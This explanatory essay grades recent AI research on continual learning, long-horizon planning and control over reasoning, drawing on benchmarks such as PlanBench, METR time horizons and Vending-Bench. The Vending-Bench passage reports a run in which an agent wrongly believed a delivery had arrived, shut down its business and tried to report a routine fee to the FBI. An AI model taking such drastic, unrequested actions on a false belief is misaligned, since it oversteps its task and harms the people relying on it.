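The test used SQuAD passages and a model with seven billion parameters. The model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training on the passages, and only 33.5% after training on a passage's own text. Training with notes it wrote before reinforcement learning raised the score to 39.7%, compared with 46.3% for notes by the much larger GPT-4.1 and 47.0% for notes it wrote after reinforcement learning. When the model learned 200 passages at once, it scored 43.8%.

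SEAL shows that a model can learn how to study, but it doesn't solve forgetting. As the researchers added passages one after another, the model gradually got worse on the earlier ones, though it didn't collapse like the 1989 network. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check that rejects or scales down updates that would do too much damage. SEAL is also slow to train, because testing one set of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds.

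In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) at Google changed the network itself. They compare current models to a patient who remembers the distant past but can't form new memories. Their design, Hope, contains blocks of weights that update at different speeds. Fast blocks adapt to recent text, and slow blocks keep knowledge that the fast ones may overwrite. The team fitted such blocks to Llama 3 models and taught them to sort text into new categories, such as 77 kinds of request to a bank, introducing a few categories at a time. These models beat both elastic weight consolidation and ordinary in-context learning.

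They then had models learn Kalamang and Manchu one after the other from material in the prompt. In-context learning did much worse than when it handled each language separately, and versions of Hope with more memory levels declined less. But neither experiment tests accumulation, because knowing Kalamang is little help with Manchu. The full Hope design was also poor at finding exact details. On a test that hid several items in a text of 16,000 tokens, it scored 14.8%, while a standard network scored 61.4% and a Hope variant that kept the standard attention mechanism scored 60.8%. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, says in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that the results don't resolve forgetting.

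The training method also affects how much a model forgets. In 2025, Idan Shenfeld and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained models on new tasks by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates supplied answers. For the same improvement on the new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. It strengthens answers the model already gives some of the time, so it tends to find a solution close to the model's existing behaviour, while imitating supplied answers can change that behaviour much more. This helps explain how developers can add skills through repeated rounds of training. Reinforcement learning is less useful for teaching new facts, because if a model never guesses a new colleague's name, there is no correct answer to reward.

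Robots also need to adapt. According to NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026), Ying Wang and colleagues, including LeCun, developed a way for a robot to adjust its model of its surroundings during planning, for instance when an object is lighter than expected. This is learning after deployment, but correcting for one object's weight falls far short of building a theory.

### Is this the main remaining obstacle?

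In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the lack of continual learning was a major bottleneck that nobody would remove within a few years. He compared using written notes to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. That October, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel that models can't simply remember what they're told, and that fixing this and other weaknesses would take about a decade.

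Researchers at Anthropic were more optimistic. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, but none of the systems described above is one.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel also gives the best case against his own view. New employees often need six months to become useful, but a model might not have to change its weights if the text from those six months fit into its prompt. A rough calculation suggests that it might fit. An employee who reads, hears and writes 20,000 words a day for 125 working days gets through 2.5 million words, or about 3.3 million tokens. Google already offered a context of two million tokens in 2024.

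Patel replies that people learn by compressing experience rather than storing all of it, and he thinks the compression helps them generalise. A growing prompt also takes more computation to process, and what a model learns from one customer doesn't help it with the next. He adds that some skills, such as building a business or winning an election, can't be practised thousands of times in a simulator, so a model has to learn them from scarce real-world experience.

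Over short periods, the evidence so far favours giving a model context and notes rather than changing its weights. GPT-6 Astra played unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people when its software preserved its reasoning from move to move, even though later levels built on earlier ones. SEAL's base model could understand the SQuAD passages when they were in its prompt, but answered fewer than half the questions after training on its own notes. Nobody has shown that context and notes work over six months of varied work. Companies may have other reasons to keep weights fixed. Goodhart notes that a model that keeps learning could behave differently for different users, which makes it harder to secure and to trust.

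### New theorems and new concepts

Mathematics is a good place to look for accumulation because its definitions explicitly build on one another. But a model can prove a new theorem by combining concepts that mathematicians have published, which shows that it can use accumulated knowledge but not that it can add new concepts.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, comes closer. It keeps a collection of programs, has language models modify the best ones, and tests the results. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work needs. Each solution builds on earlier ones, but they all address the same problem.

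DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, did invent reusable concepts. It looked for pieces its solutions shared, named them, and used them in later programs. On list problems, it defined a function to find the largest element, used that to find the nth largest, and used that to sort a list. This is Russell's "doubles" repeated in layers, though only in small domains and with a starting set of functions that people had chosen.

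Researchers could look for the same pattern in new mathematics. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, they can trace which definitions each proof depends on. If a model keeps using its own definitions in later proofs on other subjects, and those proofs become longer or impossible without them, it is building new concepts on its earlier ones.

### Grade and route

AI has partly achieved learning that accumulates. Models can use a large store of existing concepts to learn something new, and current chatbots can readily suggest what affects traffic on a bridge. These abilities came mainly from scaling up pretraining. The training text already contained concepts that people had spent centuries developing, so this progress doesn't refute Russell's argument about raw data.

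Graded separately, continual learning in deployment is open. Notes and retrieval preserve information outside the model, and new training methods reduce forgetting, but there is no good evidence that a deployed system keeps getting better at new kinds of work over months. This grade could change quickly if someone ran the six-month test, since current systems with good notes might do better on it than the recall benchmarks suggest. Only narrow systems, such as DreamCoder, have met the requirement of inventing concepts and building on them.

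## Judging planning over long periods

Russell wanted machines to invent actions as well as concepts. In his getAbstract interview, he called planning over long time scales the most important item on his list. AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, he said, but driving to work takes tens of millions of motor decisions. People manage this by thinking at dozens of levels, from small movements of the steering wheel to the whole trip, a week-long project or a career.

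In his book, Russell estimated that a PhD takes about a trillion actions, far too many to plan one by one. But people can treat "apply for a visa" as a single step, because they get the concept from their language and culture and know roughly how to do it. A plan for a summer of archaeology in Nepal then needs only a dozen or so steps. In 1910, getting a seat on a plane meant a long and unpredictable correspondence with aeronautical pioneers. Buying a plane ticket has since become another ready-made step.

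According to Russell, machines lacked a method for constructing the hierarchy of actions. If somebody supplied the hierarchy, along with ways to break each action down, the algorithms of 2019 could already build a plan and start on it while its later parts were still vague. He imagined a robot that knows only that it can send electric currents to its motors. An engineer can train it to stand by rewarding it for raising its head, but then the engineer has supplied the idea of standing. Russell wanted the robot to discover for itself that standing up is useful because it makes walking, shaking hands and seeing over a wall possible. He thought this was the most important step towards human-level AI, and that it might come at any moment from combining existing ideas.

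### How options shorten a search

Researchers call such an extended action an option. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced the standard definition in 1999. As Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) explain in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of the field, an option has three parts:

- an initiation set, the situations in which it can start;
- a policy, which chooses actions while it runs;
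- a termination function, which gives the probability that it stops in each situation.

"Leave the room" can start anywhere in a room, steers towards the door, and stops in the corridor.

Suppose a delivery robot can move one metre in any of four directions, and the post room is 20 moves away. There are 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, possible sequences of 20 moves. If the robot instead chooses among five larger actions, such as leaving the room or following the corridor to its end, and the trip takes four of them, there are only 5^4, or 625, sequences. Searching is much easier with four decisions than with 20, even though a sensible search would never try all trillion sequences, since many lead to the same spot. Learning is easier too, because the robot has fewer decisions to credit or blame for the result.

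Options can also hinder an agent. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door, which needs an unusual push and jiggle. An agent that chose each movement separately might discover this. In principle, the best way to do any task can be written as a sequence of single actions, so options can speed up learning but can't improve on the best possible result.

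This makes options hard to learn from reward alone, since reward on a single task does little to preserve them. In 2001 Amy McGovern and Andrew Barto had a program look for bottlenecks, such as doorways, that successful attempts pass through, and build options for reaching them. That worked in small grid worlds. The option-critic method, from 2017, learned all its options from the reward and did reasonably well on Atari games. But its options tended to degenerate, with one option taking over the whole task or each option stopping after a step or so. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a hierarchy can take more data and computation than solving the task without one, so it is worthwhile only if the agent reuses what it finds.

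Russell's own example of progress was a DeepMind program that played capture the flag in the video game Quake III. Its designers claimed it built a representation with several time scales. Russell said he wasn't completely sure what they meant, but thought it sounded promising.

### Twenty thousand steps without a hierarchy

In April 2019, some months before Russell's book came out, a program called OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the program acted about 7.5 times a second, or roughly 20,000 times per game.

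OpenAI Five used a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning through self-play, to choose every action directly, without built-in options. OpenAI had written in 2018 that researchers, including its own, generally believed tasks with long time horizons would need fundamental advances such as hierarchical reinforcement learning. The result suggested that they had underestimated existing algorithms run at a large enough scale. It also bears on whether long-range planning would emerge from a sufficiently complex training environment, one of the questions that divided Cremer's interviewees.

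But OpenAI Five didn't learn by connecting each action to a victory 20,000 steps later. Late in training, its designers multiplied the value of a reward by 0.9997 for every step of delay:

0.9997^2,310 ≈ 0.5

0.9997^20,000 ≈ 0.0025

A reward lost half its value for every 2,310 steps it was delayed, or about five minutes. At the first move, an eventual win counted for only 0.25 percent of its full value. The program also earned intermediate rewards, chosen by people, for things like collecting gold and destroying towers. These rewards served some of the same purposes as subgoals in a hierarchy. Hand-written scripts handled a few decisions, such as the order in which to buy equipment.

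The program also needed about 45,000 years' worth of play. Scale can evidently make up for a missing hierarchy when a fast simulator is available, but a program can't get that much practice at a task like doing a PhD.

### Actions borrowed from human text

Language models got around the problem differently. Human writing contains names for many actions and instructions for breaking them into smaller ones, and a model learns many of these actions during pretraining. To turn the model into an agent, developers let it choose a step, use software to carry out that step, and add the result to the prompt before the model chooses again.

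Google's SayCan, from 2022, is a simple example. Engineers had already trained its robot in a long list of skills. When someone reported a spilled drink, a language model rated how useful each skill would be, and a second component estimated whether the robot could perform it from where it was. The robot then carried out the skill with the best combined score, such as finding a sponge, and repeated the process. Programming agents have a much larger library of skills. They can run a program's tests in one step, although the computer executes millions of instructions to do it.

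On a strict reading, borrowing actions from people avoids Russell's item, because people discovered those actions. The model has been given the hierarchy, a situation Russell considered manageable in 2019. But by his own account, people also inherit most of their actions. Nobody invents the plane ticket independently, so it would be odd to require this of a machine before counting it as human-level. Borrowing is probably enough for ordinary human tasks. It doesn't help where the useful actions have no name yet, and Russell wanted machines to find those too.

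Some agents add to the library themselves. Voyager (2023), by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, used GPT-4 to play Minecraft. It wrote a short program for each task, stored the ones that worked, and called them from later programs. Its progress levelled off when the researchers ran it without the stored programs. DreamCoder also built new functions out of earlier ones, but Voyager began with ready-made commands for moving and mining, and GPT-4's training data probably included a great deal about Minecraft.

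### Finding actions in recordings

The closest recent attempt at discovery comes from Google. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, looked for extended actions inside a network trained only to predict the next small one:

1. They recorded expert agents visiting coloured locations in a set order, either in a grid world or as a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings didn't state the agents' goals.
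2. They trained a network to predict each next action, then froze its weights.
3. They added a controller that adjusts the network's internal activity. In training, the controller could use a summary of the whole recording, but a penalty limited how much information it passed on.
4. The controller learned to hold one adjustment for many steps and to switch when the agent moved on to a new location. Each adjustment amounted to an action such as "go to blue".
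5. Reinforcement learning then chose among these adjustments, on longer tasks with the locations in new orders and a reward only at the end.

Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on those tasks, because even the pretrained network had about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding by trying random actions. With the discovered actions, the system learned to succeed most of the time. Freezing the network was essential. When the researchers trained it together with the controller, the controller usually switched once at the start and never again, much like the degenerate options of earlier methods.

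This overcomes part of the difficulty that held the field back in 2019. However, the system recovered a hierarchy that was already present in the behaviour of expert agents as they travelled from one location to the next, and Russell's robot has no expert to learn from. Kobayashi and colleagues also caution that they used small, controlled environments, and they leave larger models for future work.

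### Stacking blocks under false names

Formal planning problems test whether a machine can put given actions in the right order. Each problem defines a starting situation, a goal, and the possible actions, including what must be true before each action and what the action changes, so software can check any proposed plan.

PlanBench, which Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests language models on planning problems. Its best-known task, Blocksworld, is to find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks. A disguised version keeps the rules but changes the words, so picking up a block becomes "attack" and unstacking one becomes "feast". The new names don't affect a conventional planning program.

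Early models did much worse on the disguised problems. GPT-4 solved about 35% of the ordinary problems, but none of the conventional language models the team tested in 2024 solved even 5% of the disguised ones. That September, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. It solved only about 24% of larger problems that needed at least 20 steps.

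PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 moves or fewer. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder ones, with up to 477 blocks and some plans of over 1,000 steps. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight areas, including deliveries and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and also replaced every name with a random string. The models had to answer without tools. The table, which includes results from a 2026 revision, compares the models with Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

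| System | Solved, normal names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's lead over the planner is too small to mean much. Its score on transport problems rose from 30 to 34 when the names became random, which should have made the problems harder, so chance can apparently change the score in one area by several problems. Gemini also solved only 16 planetary rover problems, compared with 31 for Scorpion Maidu. The planner had one processor core and half an hour per problem, while the models used vastly more computing power. Any valid plan counted, however long. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and rebuilt the stacks, which works but wastes moves. Conventional planners remain clearly better at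 finding the shortest plan.

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it recognised four of the eight areas despite the random names. For instance, it identified Sokoban from its rules. It may have drawn on similar problems from its training there. But in the four areas it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems in total than it had with normal names. The best language models can now plan without meaningful names, though in 2023 it was reasonable to claim that language models couldn't.

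Smaller models have a more specific weakness. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about eight planning skills. A statistical analysis of the answers pointed to two underlying abilities. The first is checking whether an action is allowed and what it changes. The second is working out which situations can be reached and which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second, and strength in one didn't make up for weakness in the other. Of the eight models that could properly use files to keep track of the search, seven were no more accurate overall with them.

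Nobody has shown that this split persists in the largest models. A model can also find one good plan without being able to list what every plan must include, so these results don't conflict with Gemini's.

### METR's time horizon

Real tasks rarely come with a complete list of allowed actions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on longer and less formal work, mostly in software. It estimates a model's time horizon as follows:

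1. Skilled people do the tasks while METR records how long they take. For tasks without such a record, METR estimates the time.
2. The model attempts each task several times, with tools for running code.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task in human time.
4. The point where the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

The curve has the form

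P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A horizon of four hours doesn't mean that the model worked for four hours. It means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
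| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). That March, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 appears in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). Going from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours in three years takes just over eight doublings, so the horizon doubled about every four and a half months or faster. METR's January table gave a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series since 2019 and 89 days since 2024.

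In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long enough to show where a strong model starts to fail. The uncertainty was already large below that level. METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours.

Horizons are much shorter if the model has to be reliable. On METR's earlier set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon, at 2 hours 42 minutes, but a longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes. The two figures for Opus 4.5 imply a β of about 0.58, which would put its 95% horizon at roughly two minutes, though a few faulty tasks can distort the upper end of the curve and make this estimate unreliable.

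METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because software usually has to score them. In August 2025 METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from real open-source projects. Its code passed the automated tests 38% of the time, but none of it was good enough to use without further work. That model is now old, but there is probably still a gap between passing tests and finishing a job.

Long tasks don't necessarily require long plans. A programmer can spend two days fixing one error after another, using each test result to decide what to do next. An AI agent can do the same without looking far ahead.

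### A year of running a vending machine

In some long tasks, an early mistake causes problems only much later. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs released in February 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day, finds suppliers by email, sets prices and restocks the machine. Each decision is easy, but the agent has to keep making sensible ones over a run that can exceed 20 million tokens.

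Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. Yet its worst run finished below the initial $500. In that run, it wrongly treated a delivery as having arrived, decided to close the business, and then tried to report the daily fee to the FBI as a crime. Such breakdowns didn't coincide with the agent's memory filling up, so lack of space doesn't seem to explain them.

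Andon Labs' second version simulates a full year. As of February 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, finished with about $8,000 on average, though newer models may have done better since. The company calculated that a good strategy could make around $63,000, which is a rough estimate and not a score from human players. The gap still suggests that a model could stay in business for a simulated year without running the business well.

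### Grades for discovery and execution

Discovering actions remains an open problem. Kobayashi and colleagues' system finds extended actions in the behaviour of experts, and Voyager builds them from commands that people wrote, but no general system has constructed a useful hierarchy from motor commands alone. A fair test would give an agent only the low-level controls of an unfamiliar simulated machine and a series of different jobs to do with it. If the agent defined its own actions, reused them on later jobs, and did worse when researchers removed them, it would have the ability Russell described.

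Agents partly meet the requirement to carry out long tasks. They complete many software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, but much less reliably than short ones, and they manage a simulated business poorly. These tests don't yet cover a week-long project with colleagues, one of the middle levels in Russell's example.

Progress on execution had several sources. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's jump in formal planning probably came from its training for reasoning, a new method. Pretraining supplied the named actions, and tools and stored notes let agents keep going. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell still listed decision-making over long timescales among the areas that needed conceptual breakthroughs, and he thought it too optimistic to expect more data and computing power to be enough. The role of reasoning training partly supports his view. But machines got much better at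 long tasks without the breakthrough he considered most important, a way to discover the hierarchy.

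## Judging control over one's own thinking

Someone planning a trip also has to decide how long to spend planning it and which parts deserve the most thought. Russell made this skill a separate item on his list. In his getAbstract interview, he asked for systems that direct "their own thinking, if you like", toward what is useful for the task.

In his book, he gave AlphaGo partial credit for spending its time on the lines of play most likely to improve its next move. That is fairly simple to manage because all of its computation is of one kind, exploring continuations of the game. A person wondering whether to change jobs has to choose among many kinds of thinking, such as comparing salaries, recalling past jobs or imagining a typical day.

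Two of McCarthy's items are related to this. One was introspection, which he considered irrelevant to many intellectual tasks but necessary for judging how well one is using one's thinking time. The other was rules of thumb. He thought the speed of computers hid how badly they choose what to work on, and he wanted a general reasoning program that could take advice about a subject and then run at a fixed fraction, perhaps a twentieth, of the speed of a program built for that subject. Language models can take such advice, since a strategy in the prompt greatly improved their scores on composition and on inferring causes. But they are probably far below his ratio, because Gemini 3.1 Pro used vastly more computing power than the specialised planner it roughly matched.

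### When thinking is worth its cost

Russell had worked on the theory of this problem long before he wrote his list. By 1991 he and Eric Wefald had defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in a decision minus the cost of the computation. For a single computation c, that is:

value of c = E[worth of the best choice after c] − worth of the best choice now − cost of c

Suppose action A is worth 10, and action B is worth either 16 or 2 with equal chance. B is worth 9 on average, so without further thought the best choice is A. If the agent first works out B's true worth, it will choose B half the time and get 16, and choose A the other half and get 10. The average is 13, so the computation is worthwhile if the resources it uses are worth less than 3.

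A less reliable computation is worth less. If it identifies B's worth correctly only 80% of the time, B is worth 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 2 = 13.2 on average after a good result. The agent still chooses A after a bad one. The overall average is then 11.6, so the agent should give up at most 1.6 to run the computation. If B could be worth only 9 or 5, no result would change the choice, so thinking about B would be a waste, however little time it took.

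*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the full definition, which also includes the value of whatever thinking follows the first computation. The agent should stop and act when no computation has a positive value. But Russell and Wefald acknowledged that finding the best sequence of computations is usually far too much work. According to *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018), later researchers therefore used short-sighted methods that measure only the immediate benefit of each computation. Such a method can miss the value of the first half of a proof, which may be useless without the second.

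Another shortcut is to do some of the work in advance. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Devika Subramanian, 1995) cites a 1989 method that lets a system quickly estimate how individual computations will affect what it intends to do. So the principle was old by 2019, but a practical way to apply it to varied kinds of thinking was still missing.

Control over one's own thinking may also matter less for machines than for people. Griffiths points out that a brain has fixed processing power, while engineers can often give a machine more. Computers can solve any Rubik's cube in 20 moves or fewer by looking up the answer in a huge table. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet.

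### Rewarding answers and getting longer reasoning

OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, but published few details of the reinforcement learning behind it. The Chinese company DeepSeek explained its own method the following January. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained an experimental version called R1-Zero as follows:

1. They started with a language model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and told it to write out its reasoning and then its answer.
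2. They gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers software could check.
3. For each problem, the model wrote 16 responses.
4. A program rewarded correct answers and the required format. It didn't judge the reasoning.
5. Training made the better responses more likely and the worse ones less likely, while limiting how far the model could change at once.
6. They repeated this for 10,400 rounds of 32 problems each.

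Step 5 compares each response with the others for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 responses are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

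R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although it was not rewarded for length. It increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. The released model, R1, had further training, partly to make its reasoning readable and stop it from mixing languages.

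OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1's accuracy on the AIME rose steadily as the company multiplied the computation it used, both in training and while answering. The company could also buy accuracy by running the model many times:

| Method | Average score, 2024 AIME |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 12% |
| o1, one attempt | 74% |
| o1, most common answer among 64 attempts | 83% |
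| o1, best of 1,000 attempts according to a scoring program | 93% |

The last two rows are weak evidence of control over thinking, because engineers chose the number of attempts and software chose the answer. The same is true of OpenAI's results from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. A version of o1 trained further on programming scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, which software picked from a larger set. It would have scored 156 if the submissions had been picked at random. With 10,000 submissions and no selection, it scored 362, so the extra attempts more than made up for the lack of selection.

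### Is this metareasoning?

Within one attempt, a reasoning model chooses what to think about. Each sentence it writes is a computation that affects what it writes next, and it can check a step, abandon an approach or stop. *Learning to select computations* describes metareasoning as a decision problem in which the states are the agent's beliefs, the actions are computations, and the reward reflects each computation's benefits and the resources it uses. R1-Zero's training fits this description well if we treat the text so far as the agent's beliefs. Because a model can write any kind of thinking down as text, the training also handled a variety of thinking that AlphaGo never faced.

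R1-Zero received the same reward for a correct answer after 500 tokens as after 20,000, so apart from a limit on length, its training did not directly encourage brevity. The training therefore favoured thinking that improved the answer even slightly, however many tokens it used.

Guo and colleagues report that R1 uses fewer tokens on simple problems and more on complex ones, but they admit that it still reasons excessively about some easy questions. In 2024, Xingyu Chen and colleagues gave an extreme example in which the open reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview produced 13 solutions to "2 + 3 = ?", although it had the answer from the start.

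Longer reasoning can also make an answer worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues told models that somebody had an apple and an orange, added an irrelevant probability about the variety of apple, and asked how many fruits there were. The longer Claude models reasoned, the more likely such details were to distract them. Gema and colleagues designed the tasks to find such failures, so the results show that extra reasoning can hurt but not how often it does.

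### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of gradually increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Conventional models did as well as reasoning models, or better, on the easiest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on moderately hard ones, and both kinds failed completely on the hardest. As reasoning models approached the point of failure, they began to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

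Alex Lawsen replied with a short paper that listed the model Claude Opus as his co-author, which he later called a joke, but two of its objections were serious. Some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could solve them. The Tower of Hanoi results also depended on how many moves a model could list, since n disks take 2^n − 1 moves. At roughly ten tokens per move, the solution for 15 disks takes about 330,000 tokens, and the models were limited to 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the moves instead, the models wrote one.

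However, ten disks take only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, and models were already failing at that size. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues retested models on both puzzles that July. The models easily solved large river-crossing puzzles when given only solvable ones, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when allowed to work in stages. So the river-crossing result came from an error in the test, but at least part of the Hanoi result came from a real weakness in carrying out a long procedure.

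The drop in effort is harder to interpret. Shojaee and colleagues treated it as a limitation, but giving up early is the right decision if more thinking wouldn't help, and token counts can't show whether it would.

### Several problems, one budget

In a better test of metareasoning, thinking about one problem leaves less time for the others. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each question was worth a stated number of points, and all the questions in an exam shared one token budget. The models could skip questions or answer them in any order.

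The models mostly worked through the questions in order and put less effort into later ones. The correlation between a question's position and the effort it received was −0.17 on five-question exams and −0.48 on 20-question exams. The correlation between a question's points and the effort it received was at most 0.11. On the longest exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on 23%. Telling the models to plan made them spread their effort more evenly, but didn't make them favour questions worth more points.

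The models put more effort into harder questions, but the correlation fell from 0.33 with five questions to 0.11 with 20. Fan and colleagues conclude that models keep going once they are working on a hard problem, but don't decide in advance that it deserves more time. Five of the seven models are small and fairly old, so these results alone are little evidence about the leading ones.

In *R^3-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on sets of six problems. The problems in each set shared a budget of 20% or 80% of what the same model used without a limit. They compared each score with an "oracle", the best division of the budget given how often the model had solved each problem on its own. Without tools, models solved on average 1.16 fewer problems per set than the oracle.

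The oracle knows in advance which problems the model can solve and how much of the budget each will take. No real solver knows this, so part of that gap is unavoidable. Dividing the budget equally requires no such knowledge. With the larger budget and no tools, an equal split beat the models' own choices for three of the six models according to the paper's abstract, and for four according to its main text. But this comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because the equal split is credited with a problem if any of the model's earlier attempts solved it within a sixth of the budget, whereas the model had to solve it during a single run.

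Some models did much better with tools. On the larger budget, Claude Opus 4.8 came within 3% of the oracle's score in mathematics, 4% in abstract puzzles and 11% in programming. In that version the budget limited actions such as running code, but not the reasoning between them, and the model could see how many actions it had left. So the result is good evidence that a model can ration its actions, but weaker evidence that it can ration its thinking.

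Wang and colleagues also tried a simple rule that made the model look at every problem before returning to any. With the small budget, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score from 2.60 to 4.10 out of six. The rule helped all three models in programming, where test results show whether a solution is working, but it sometimes hurt in mathematics and abstract puzzles, so a fixed rule can't replace judgement about which problem will benefit from more work.

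### Budgets and confidence

Companies have mostly left the choice of how much a model reasons to users or to separate software. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a program called a router to send each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model.

Researchers have also trained models to decide how much reasoning to use on each problem. Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *ROI-Reasoning*, first taught models to predict how much reasoning a problem would take and decide whether to attempt it. They then used reinforcement learning with a strict limit on total tokens, which gave the models a reason to save tokens that R1-Zero's reward did not. In mathematics, the trained models scored up to 417% higher than the best alternative method using the same underlying model. A relative gain that large probably means the alternative scored very low. According to Fan and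 colleagues, the trained models still take the problems in a fixed order.

To decide when to stop, a model also needs some idea of whether its current answer is right. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large language models could estimate this fairly well on suitably worded questions. Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to keep its estimates accurate. In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues at MIT therefore had the model state a confidence q, from 0 to 1, and subtracted a penalty from its reward:

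penalty = (q − 1)² if the answer is right, or q² if it is wrong

A model that is right 60% of the time receives an average penalty of 0.24 if its confidence is set at 0.6, but 0.40 if its confidence is always 1. The average penalty is lowest when confidence matches the true chance of being right, whatever that chance is. This training made the models' confidence much more accurate without making their answers less accurate.

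However, a model's confidence alone doesn't determine whether more thinking would help. A model that is only 20% sure might be about to find the answer, or it might be working on a problem it can't solve. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two thresholds. One stops the reasoning when the model is confident enough, and the other stops it when the problem looks unsolvable. The user chooses an acceptable error rate, and the method tries to meet it with as little computation as possible. This saves computation, but the stopping rule comes from outside the model.

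### Was it a breakthrough?

Reasoning models were built from existing techniques. Researchers had asked language models to reason step by step since 2022 or earlier, and ARC Prize describes o1 as fully realising this approach by using it in training as well as when answering. Reinforcement learning is decades old, and DeepSeek's algorithm for it is a simplified version of one from 2017. Guo and colleagues say that hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computing power drew out abilities that pretraining had already made possible. They also note that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some answers written by OpenAI's models.

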